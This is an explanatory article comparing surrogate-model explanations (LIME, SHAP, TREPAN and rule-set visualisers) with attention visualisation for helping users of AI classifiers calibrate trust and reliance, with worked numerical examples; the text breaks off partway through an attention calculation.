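# Surrogate Models and Attention Visualisation as Explanations for Users of AI Systems

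## What the two kinds of explanation are, and what appropriate trust means

Many AI systems give advice that a person may accept or overrule, such as recommending that a loan officer refuse a loan or marking a patch on a scan as suspicious for a doctor to review. Many of these systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted step by step to fit examples. Nobody can tell why a network produced a particular output by reading those numbers. Explainable AI is research that tries to give reasons in a form people can use, and surrogate models and attention visualisations are two of the kinds of explanation it has produced.

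A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, the target model, so that people can read the simple one instead. An attention visualisation shows numbers that a neural network uses, while computing its output, to set how much it takes from each part of the input. Developers offer both to help users decide when a system deserves trust. This use relies on two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the explanation shows what drove the output, and the second is that people who see it make better choices about accepting the output.

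### One film review, two displays

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. A common example in research is a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained one on a large collection of reviews from the website IMDB, and it labelled 93.5 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Suppose such a classifier labels the following review positive, and a user wants to know why: "A slow start, but the last hour is superb and Eastwood has never been more moving. 8/10"

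A surrogate's explanation would be a short list of weighted words, such as "superb" +0.41, "moving" +0.22, "8/10" +0.09 and "slow" −0.15 (the numbers are invented). A plus sign means that the word pushed the output towards "positive", and a minus sign that it pushed the other way. Researchers call these scores feature attributions. To produce the list, software removes words from this one review, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. LIME is the best-known method of this kind. The simple model is a local surrogate because it imitates the classifier only on inputs close to this review. A global surrogate imitates the classifier over a whole collection of reviews, and might be one long word list or a small tree of yes/no questions.

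An attention map would show the full review with some words shaded darker than others. The shading represents each word's attention weight, which is the share, between 0 and 1, that the network gave that word when combining information from all the words at one step. The weights at each step add up to 1, so darker shading on one word means paler shading elsewhere. Unlike the surrogate's scores, attention weights have no sign, so dark shading on "slow" does not show whether the word counted for or against the film. A network also has many attention heads, which perform separate calculations of this kind in parallel, so each review produces many maps, and someone has to choose one or average them.

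The two pictures can look similar on a screen, but their numbers have different origins. The surrogate's weights belong to a second model, built from observations of the classifier's inputs and outputs. The attention weights come from inside the classifier itself, but from only one of the several kinds of step it carries out.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target's outputs on stated inputs. A surrogate that gives the same label as the classifier on 95 out of 100 reviews has 95 per cent fidelity on those reviews. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reports what drives the target's output. Plausibility is whether the explanation looks convincing to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often conflated faithfulness and plausibility. In *Aligning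 Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they treated plausibility as fully independent of whether the model was right and whether the explanation is faithful.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes software that looks for a small edit that will flip a classifier's label. In 902 film reviews where a very small edit was enough, numerical ratings such as "4/10" and "10/10" were among the words that the software changed far more often than their frequency would predict. One edited review was still overwhelmingly favourable in its wording, but the classifier called it negative. This suggests that when a review contains a score, the classifier may go by the score and ignore the prose.

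Suppose the classifier that read the Eastwood review relies only on the rating, so that deleting "superb" leaves the label unchanged but changing "8/10" to "2/10" reverses it. A display that highlights "superb" and "moving" would be plausible to almost anyone, since a human reader would point to the same words, but it would be unfaithful because those words don't affect the label. A display that put all its weight on "8/10" would be faithful, and would rightly worry a user who thought the label was based on the writing.

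A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be wrong about why a model makes its predictions. Warm words and high scores usually occur together in reviews, so a surrogate that uses only adjectives could agree with a classifier that reads the scores on nearly every ordinary review, and be wrong about the reason each time. The two would disagree if someone swapped the scores, so a fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. Treating fidelity as proof of faithfulness means assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on this assumption, which they describe but do not endorse.

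Testing is needed to establish how often classifiers have hidden drivers of this kind. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found film-review classifiers that responded to mentions of a film's genre. But Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested eight word patterns that were associated with one label or the other in IMDB reviews, and none proved to be a shortcut. They had a language model rewrite reviews to remove each pattern while keeping the opinion, and the classifier's output changed by less than one percentage point on average. They tested only those patterns on one trained model, so the result does not show that film-review classifiers in general are free of shortcuts.

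A user cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Bastings and colleagues applied four common attribution methods to the same sentence and classifier. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two, including LIME, gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. If a developer had suspected that the classifier had attached a label to the actor's name, whether they found support would have depended on the method they used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should have no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the highest-scoring words to see whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and according to the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of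 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their results can vary across tasks and models. Any explanation shorter than the model also leaves something out, so it makes more sense to ask how faithful an explanation is than whether it is faithful.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but unfaithful explanation of that prediction. The judge forms a belief about the program and then acts. Researchers who study automation use separate terms for the belief and the act.

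Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed work on how people use autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines. They define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which for AI advice means whether a person accepts or overrules an output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because attitudes shape intentions, and people can act on their intentions only as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but leave it off because switching it on takes too long.

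People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See call these misuse and disuse. In work on AI advice, the usual terms are overreliance, accepting outputs that are wrong, and underreliance, rejecting outputs that are right.

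Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, such as a widely used 12-item scale whose answers they average into one number, and they measure reliance by counting choices. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, show how mixing up the two can make results look contradictory when they may not be. One experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, reported that explanations raised "trust", meaning the share of cases where people followed the machine. Another, on university admissions, reported that explanations left "trust" unchanged, but measured it with a survey. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) points out that people may also follow an AI they do not trust, because they think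 even less of their own ability or would rather not carry the responsibility.

More trust is not always better, so we need a way to tell when trust is appropriate. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) use the word "contract" for what the user trusts the system to do, such as be accurate or not discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, and a user's trust is warranted if that ability is what causes the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right, but would trust a broken model with the same interface just as much. Researchers could test for this by measuring people's trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring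 again. Only the part of the trust that changes with the model's quality is warranted.

On this account, an explanation works if it raises trust in a system that can keep the contract or distrust in one that cannot. An explanation can even make a poor model useful. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right half the time but whose mistakes follow a pattern. If it were right for 90 per cent of one half of the applicants and 10 per cent of the other half, a loan officer who learned the pattern could follow the model for the first half, do the opposite for the second, and be right 90 per cent of the time.

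### One hundred cases

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. To see how this differs from trust, suppose an AI advises on 100 yes/no questions and is right on 80. Because the questions are yes/no, a user who rejects wrong advice always gets the right answer. Ana accepts all the advice. Ben accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Carla accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones.

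| User | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | Wrong advice rejected | Times agreed | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 76 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 86 | 86 |
| Carla | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 65 | 75 |

Ben comes closest to appropriate reliance and is the only one who does better than the AI alone. Carla catches the most mistakes but also rejects 20 good answers.

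Suppose the developer adds an explanation to the screen and the average trust score rises. The questionnaire would give the same result in four different cases. People who used to behave like Carla may now behave like Ben, which takes them from 75 to 86. They may instead behave like Ana, which takes them from 75 to 80 but raises the number of wrong answers they accept from 5 to 20. People who used to behave like Ben may now behave like Ana and drop from 86 to 80. Or everybody may feel better about the system but choose as they did before.

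Trust that matches the system's overall accuracy is not enough either. A user who knows only that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and so accepts 80 out of 100 answers at random, can expect to accept 64 right ones and reject 4 wrong ones, for a score of 68. Trust also needs what Lee and See call specificity, which means that it follows what the system can do in a particular function or at a particular moment, rather than on average.

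Simple counts of behaviour also have gaps. The number of agreements rises in each of the first three changes, including the harmful one. The final score is more informative, but it treats all mistakes as equal. If an error on one of the AI's 20 weak cases counted twice as much as an error elsewhere, Ana's mistakes would total 40, Carla's 30 and Ben's 24, and Carla would overtake Ana. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance and only 8 under-reliance.

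Most of those experiments also had people answer before they saw the advice, which makes a finer measure possible. Suppose Ben, working alone, gets 60 of the AI's 80 right cases and 12 of its 20 wrong ones, a score of 72. After seeing the advice, he switches to the AI's answer in 16 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, so his relative AI reliance is 0.80. He keeps his own answer in 10 of the 12 cases where only he was right, so his relative self-reliance is 0.83. A plain count of overreliance includes the 8 cases where Ben and the AI made the same mistake, but researchers leave them out of these two rates because agreement there need not show that he deferred to the AI.

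Even an excellent score does not show that the display is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

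## The case for surrogate models

Supporters of surrogate models argue that people who have to act on a prediction can use their own knowledge to judge it if it comes with reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, observe that a doctor will not operate on a patient just because "the model said so". *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), their paper that introduced LIME, gives the full argument, using the example of a program that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu before deciding whether to accept the prediction.

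Such checks are needed even when a model has a good test score. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on examples held back from training, but these often share the quirks of the training examples. In one medical data set, patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that used the ID number would do well in testing and badly on new patients. The accuracy figure would not reveal the problem, but anyone would notice "patient ID" at the top of a list of the model's reasons.

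Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using a collection of online discussion posts that researchers had used for years. It correctly labelled 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. But the explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group.

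People can check a readable model's reasons directly, without a surrogate, but Ribeiro and colleagues argue that readable models may suit some fields, such as medicine, and not others. For instance, a scoring formula with five to ten items is too small to sort texts. A method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs works on any model, including models that nobody has built yet, and it lets a developer compare two very different models through explanations of the same form. Ten years later, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes such methods as attractive for the same reason, because researchers can keep a high-performing model and still recover some account of its reasoning.

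A surrogate simple enough to read will rarely match a complex model everywhere. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore require it to match only near the input the user cares about, where a simple model can fit much as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve.

### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person would recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels. The explanation uses only these parts, though the target model may work with something different, such as long rows of numbers that stand for words.

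The software then makes many perturbations of the input. For each one, it randomly picks how many parts to keep and which ones, deletes the other words or greys out the other patches, and runs the target on what remains. More runs take more time. With 5,000 perturbations, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

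Perturbations that resemble the original input count for more. If $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the input $x$ and a perturbation $z$, the weight of the perturbation is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as more parts go missing. With the cosine distance that Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for text and an illustrative width of 0.25, a perturbation of a review with 20 different words has a weight of 0.99 if it lacks one word, 0.25 if it lacks ten, and less than 0.001 if it lacks 18.

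Finally, LIME fits a simple model $g$ to the target's recorded outputs. Usually $g$ is linear, which means that it starts from a constant and adds one fixed number for each part that is present. LIME chooses the numbers to make the weighted squared error small:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the target's output for the perturbation, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros that records which parts are present. An explanation with hundreds of numbers would be no use to anybody, so the full objective adds a penalty $\Omega(g)$ for complexity:

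$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\,\bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)\,\bigr]$$

The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the model in a family $G$ of readable models that best balances closeness to the target against simplicity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to $K$ words by setting the penalty to zero up to that limit and infinity beyond it. Trying every set of $K$ words would take too long, so the software first selects $K$ words with the lasso, a fitting method that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits weights for those words alone.

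For example, suppose a classifier gives the probability that a review is positive, and the review contains "great" and "slow". There are four possible perturbations, counting the unchanged review. A surrogate with a constant of 0.5, a weight of +0.4 for "great" and a weight of −0.2 for "slow" reproduces the classifier's output on all four.

| Words present | Target's output | Surrogate's output |
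|---|---|---|
| "great" and "slow" | 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| "great" only | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| "slow" only | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The error is zero on every row, so the proximity weights make no difference here. They matter when words interact. Suppose the words are "not" and "good", and the target gives 0.5 with neither, 0.9 with "good" alone, 0.4 with "not" alone and 0.1 with both. Adding the two words' separate effects predicts 0.8 for "not good" instead of 0.1, so no linear surrogate can match all four outputs, and the proximity weights determine how the error is distributed among them.

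Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge limits of this kind. If the target's behaviour is strongly curved even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The chosen parts may also be unable to express the model's reason. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". The researchers suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the target on the perturbed inputs and showing the user the result.

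Ten years after LIME was introduced, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends it for quickly explaining one patient's prediction, but not for consistently explaining a model's predictions overall. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a kind of decision tree, citing LIME's low fidelity and explanations that change with the random sample.

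### Shapley values and SHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's proximity weights because they seemed sensible, and other weights would give different explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a principled choice. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each part of the input. This let them use a result from game theory, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. They treat the parts of the input as the players and the target's output as the payout.

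A player's Shapley value is the average change in the payout when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. In the review with "great" and "slow", "great" raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9 if it joins first and from 0.3 to 0.7 if it joins second. Both changes are +0.4, so its Shapley value is +0.4. By the same reasoning, the value for "slow" is −0.2. LIME gave the same values because the words do not interact.

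With $M$ parts in all, and $v(S)$ for the target's output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all the parts, and $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change part $i$ makes when it joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

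Lundberg and Lee call their method SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They proved that Shapley values are the only numbers of this form with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the constant and the numbers add up to the target's output for this input.
- **Missingness:** a part that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the target changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, the number for that part does not go down.

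Supporters prefer SHAP mainly because only one set of numbers gives an additive explanation with these properties, once the user has defined what it means for a part to be missing.

Deleting a word from a review is easy, but most models that use a patient's age cannot run with the age left blank. SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. In practice, software often fills the gaps with values from other cases and averages the resulting outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the correctness of the attributions depends on how this step defines the output for an incomplete input.

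The number of sets is another difficulty. A review with 20 different words has more than a million subsets, and the formula uses all of them. Lundberg and Lee's solution, Kernel SHAP, turns out to be a weighted linear fit just like LIME's, but without the complexity penalty and with different weights. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the weight for a set $S$ as

$$\mu(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

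For an input with four parts, the formula gives a weight of 0.25 to each perturbation that keeps one part, 0.125 to each that keeps two, and 0.25 to each that keeps three. A perturbation that removes almost everything therefore counts as much as one that removes almost nothing, whereas LIME would nearly ignore the first. The complete input and the empty one get infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match the target exactly on those two. Fitting the surrogate to all the subsets gives the exact Shapley values. Software normally fits it to a sample of the subsets to get an estimate, and Lundberg and Lee found that this took fewer runs of the target than earlier ways of estimating Shapley values.

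*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, reports that the choice between the two sets of weights significantly affects the explanation when the target is not linear. An example that Lundberg and Lee used with people shows how large the effect can be. A sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 to the score if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, +1. Cough also gets +1, and the two values add up to the score of 2.

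A LIME-style surrogate can be fitted to the same example with illustrative proximity weights of 1 for the patient as she is, 0.5 for each perturbation with one symptom and 0.1 for the perturbation with none. The best linear fit gives fever and cough coefficients of −1.4 each. They are negative because removing either symptom from this patient raises the score. LIME's coefficients describe how small changes to this input would affect the score, whereas SHAP takes the difference between this patient's score and the score of somebody with no symptoms and divides it among the symptoms. A user who doesn't know which method produced the numbers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about fever.

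Lundberg and Lee described this scoring rule to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the credit for the score between the symptoms. They also asked how three men should split money they had earned according to the best score any of them achieved. The men got five, four and no questions right, so they earned five dollars, and the Shapley values are three dollars, two dollars and nothing. The most common answers, among 30 people for the symptoms and 52 for the money, agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods. This is some evidence that SHAP is plausible, because it suggests that Shapley values match how people like to divide credit. But the participants already knew the rule that produced the output, so their answers do not show whether SHAP helps people learn how an unfamiliar model works or decide when to trust it.

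*From XAI to Stories* (2026) calls SHAP and LIME the two most widely adopted techniques for explaining a model after training.

### Copying the whole model

A doctor may want reasons for one prediction, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how it behaves in general. The idea of copying a whole model is much older than LIME. Craven and Shavlik's 1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a label. Craven and Shavlik held that designers and users can be confident in a system only if they understand how it reaches its decisions.

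Ordinary tree-building software learns from a fixed set of examples. Each question splits the examples into smaller groups, so few are left for choosing the questions near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN can generate more examples and use the network to label them. For example, to choose a question for patients over 60 with high blood pressure, it generates as many such patients as it needs. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

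TREPAN also chooses which branch of the tree to extend next. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of all cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree's and the network's predictions differ. Suppose 40 per cent of cases reach one branch and the predictions differ on a tenth of them, while 10 per cent reach another branch and the predictions differ on half. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN extends the smaller branch first. It stops when the remaining branches are nearly uniform or the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions. A question may take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which tests more at each step but takes longer to read.

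They compared TREPAN's trees with the networks and with trees that C4.5, a standard program, had learned directly from the data. All figures are percentages on test examples.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
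| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

On all four tasks, the copies were more accurate than the trees learned directly from the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The copies could also be much smaller. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. But the networks were tiny by today's standards, with at most 40 units in their one hidden layer. Craven and Shavlik also judged how easy the trees would be to understand by counting questions and symbols, and did not ask anybody to read them.

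Later researchers built interactive systems that showed global surrogates to people. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) argue that a single decision tree is too rigid for a complex model because every path starts with the same question. Their system, SuRE, displays a set of rules instead. One rule from their diabetes example covers people younger than 37.3 with insulin below 115 and glucose below 136.

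To produce the rules, SuRE trains 100 decision trees on the target's outputs. It treats every path from the top of a tree as a possible rule and keeps those that meet the user's limits on how often a rule must agree with the target, how many cases it must cover and how many conditions it may have. It then selects a small set of rules by repeatedly adding the one that covers the most cases not yet covered. Finally, it merges rules that begin with the same conditions into a hierarchy and draws them with all the conditions on one feature, such as glucose, in one column.

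Yuan and colleagues compared these rules with single surrogate trees on ten data sets, requiring each rule to agree with the target on at least 85 per cent of the cases it covered. On most of the data sets, rules with only two conditions were enough to cover every case, while a single tree needed longer paths. This required more rules, though usually no more than about 15. When they raised the required agreement towards 90 per cent, coverage fell on all ten data sets. A user who insists on accurate rules may therefore get no description of some of the target's behaviour.

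They then tested whether people could read the display, using 24 student volunteers with some experience of machine learning. After a short training session, the volunteers answered questions about a model that predicted whether people would default on loans. For example, they had to say which rule a numbered symbol stood for, or click on the symbol that covered the fewest applications. At least 22 of the 24 volunteers correctly answered each of the ten questions that counted. That is a very good result for an unfamiliar picture, but the questions were about what the picture showed. None tested whether the volunteers could predict what the model would do with a new applicant or decide whether to accept one of its predictions.

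Yuan and colleagues also watched seven practitioners from a banking company use SuRE to write a summary of the loan model. The practitioners almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, even when longer rules were on the screen. They often wanted to change a threshold to see what would happen, but SuRE did not let them.

*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) builds on both findings. Its surrogate consists of decision stumps, which are trees with a single question, such as whether a measurement is above 0.15. A method called AdaBoost adds the stumps one at a time, giving the cases that the latest stump got wrong more weight when it fits the next one. The stumps then vote. A stump that is wrong on 10 per cent of the cases, by weight, gets a vote of about 2.2, and a stump that does no better than a coin toss gets no vote.

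DeforestVis builds 50 surrogates with more and more stumps and plots the fidelity of each, so that the user can choose a balance between simplicity and fidelity. On a data set of 699 breast tumours, three stumps matched the target's label on more than 97 per cent of the training cases, and 11 stumps matched it on all of them. On diabetes data, eight stumps reached just over 90 per cent, and even the best surrogate, with many more, reached only about 96 per cent. The user can also move a threshold and see which cases then fall on the other side. This changes only the surrogate, so a doctor who corrects a rule in DeforestVis does not correct the system that makes the predictions.

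The high fidelity figures come from a favourable case. The target was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which people can already partly read, and Chatzimparmpas and colleagues chose it because it led to fewer rules than the alternatives they had tried. Each stump uses only one feature, so a vote among stumps may also miss effects that depend on two features together. The researchers interviewed five experts for about an hour and a half each. The experts liked the system, though two said it took a lot of learning. The interviews included no task with right and wrong answers.

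### Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments with people

People may be able to read a surrogate without making better decisions with it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested decisions directly, which is a large part of why supporters cite their paper. They distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it.

"Why Should I Trust You?" used simulated users to test explanations of single predictions. The researchers marked a random quarter of the words in a set of product reviews as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation, removed the marked words from it and checked whether the surrogate's output changed. LIME led to better judgements than the three alternatives tested, for every type of classifier. But a simulated user recognises every untrustworthy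 word and never loses patience, so this result shows how much useful information the explanations contain, not how people would use them.

The experiments with people examined trust in whole models. Users don't have time to read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure called SP-LIME that selects a few cases to show them. It favours cases whose explanations contain words that matter in many other cases, and skips those that would repeat what the user has already seen.

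They returned to the posts about atheism and Christianity and trained one classifier on the original posts, including headers, and another on posts from which they had removed many of the words that would be useless for classifying text from elsewhere. To find out which was better, they collected 819 web pages about each subject. The original classifier labelled 57.3 per cent of these pages correctly and the cleaned one 69.0 per cent. On held-back posts, the original scored 94.0 per cent and the cleaned one 88.6 per cent, so anyone who relied on the usual test score would have picked the worse classifier.

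The participants were Mechanical Turk workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw explanations of up to six words from both classifiers for six posts, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The four groups of 100 people differed in the type of explanation and in how the software had selected the posts. In each group, most people chose the better classifier, and the group with LIME explanations and posts selected by SP-LIME did best.

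The groups without LIME saw explanations from a simpler method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the label changes. Since they also did well, some of the benefit must come from showing influential words, with or without a surrogate. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the posts alone. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection without noticing what was wrong with it.

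In another experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, once for each person, and showed each new version to five more people. This gave 50 classifiers, and a further round gave 250. The workers spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each round and did not know that the web pages existed, yet accuracy on those pages improved. When SP-LIME selected the posts, workers removed about 200 words from each line of classifiers over the three rounds, and at least half of the users had picked 174 of them. With randomly selected posts, they removed about 157 words, and the classifiers improved less.

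These two experiments suit the method well because the explanations were lists of words, and the faults were words such as "Posting", which any reader can see are irrelevant to religion. The results support the claim that people can use what they already know to find a model's bad reasons. They are weaker evidence that people can do this when a bad reason looks plausible, or when they do not know enough to tell good reasons from bad.

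In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the other two mislabelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf.

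The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that had contributed to each label, and answered again.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

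The change is large and, for this classifier, in the right direction. But Ribeiro and colleagues had built the fault in and chosen pictures that revealed it, and 12 students suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. Users of a real system would have to find such pictures themselves, among many that reveal nothing. No control group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look at the pictures. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so trust may have fallen because explanations make people more suspicious of any model. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed to check that students still trusted a sound classifier after seeing its explanations.

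## The case for showing attention

LIME, SHAP and TREPAN all learn about the target model by running it on many inputs and fitting a simpler model to the results. Supporters of attention visualisation consider this needlessly indirect, because a network with attention already computes a weight for each part of the input and uses those weights to produce its output. Anybody with access to the network can save the weights as it runs and display them, without fitting a second model and having to check how well it matches the first.

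*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes attention weights as part of a network's "native information-routing pathway", because they govern how information passes from patches of an image to the position from which the network's answer is computed. On this view, a display built from the weights reflects the computation more closely than an estimate of importance made afterwards.

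Recording attention also takes little computation. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, estimates that explaining a large language model with LIME or SHAP takes several hundred thousand runs of the model, whereas one run yields every attention weight. LIME's scores can also change with the random sample, while a fixed network normally produces the same attention weights for the same input.

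This argument shows only that the network used the weights. Researchers disagree about whether a heavily weighted word also drove the output.

### How a network computes attention

Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built around attention. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and square patches in an image. It represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors layer by layer. The attention step in each layer brings information from other tokens into each vector.

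*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the calculation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For one position, the calculation has four steps:

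1. Multiply the position's query by each token's key, number by number, and add up the products. The total is high when the query and the key match.
2. Divide each total by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors.
3. Apply the softmax: raise the number $e$ to the power of each score and divide each result by the sum of the results. This gives the attention weights.
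4. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose a review contains only the words "superb", "slow" and "the", and one position has the query (1, 1, 1, 1). The words' keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), respectively. Values are also vectors, but one invented number for each word is enough here.

| Word | Query times key | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
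|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 2.00 |
| "slow" | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | −2 | −0.49 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.00 |

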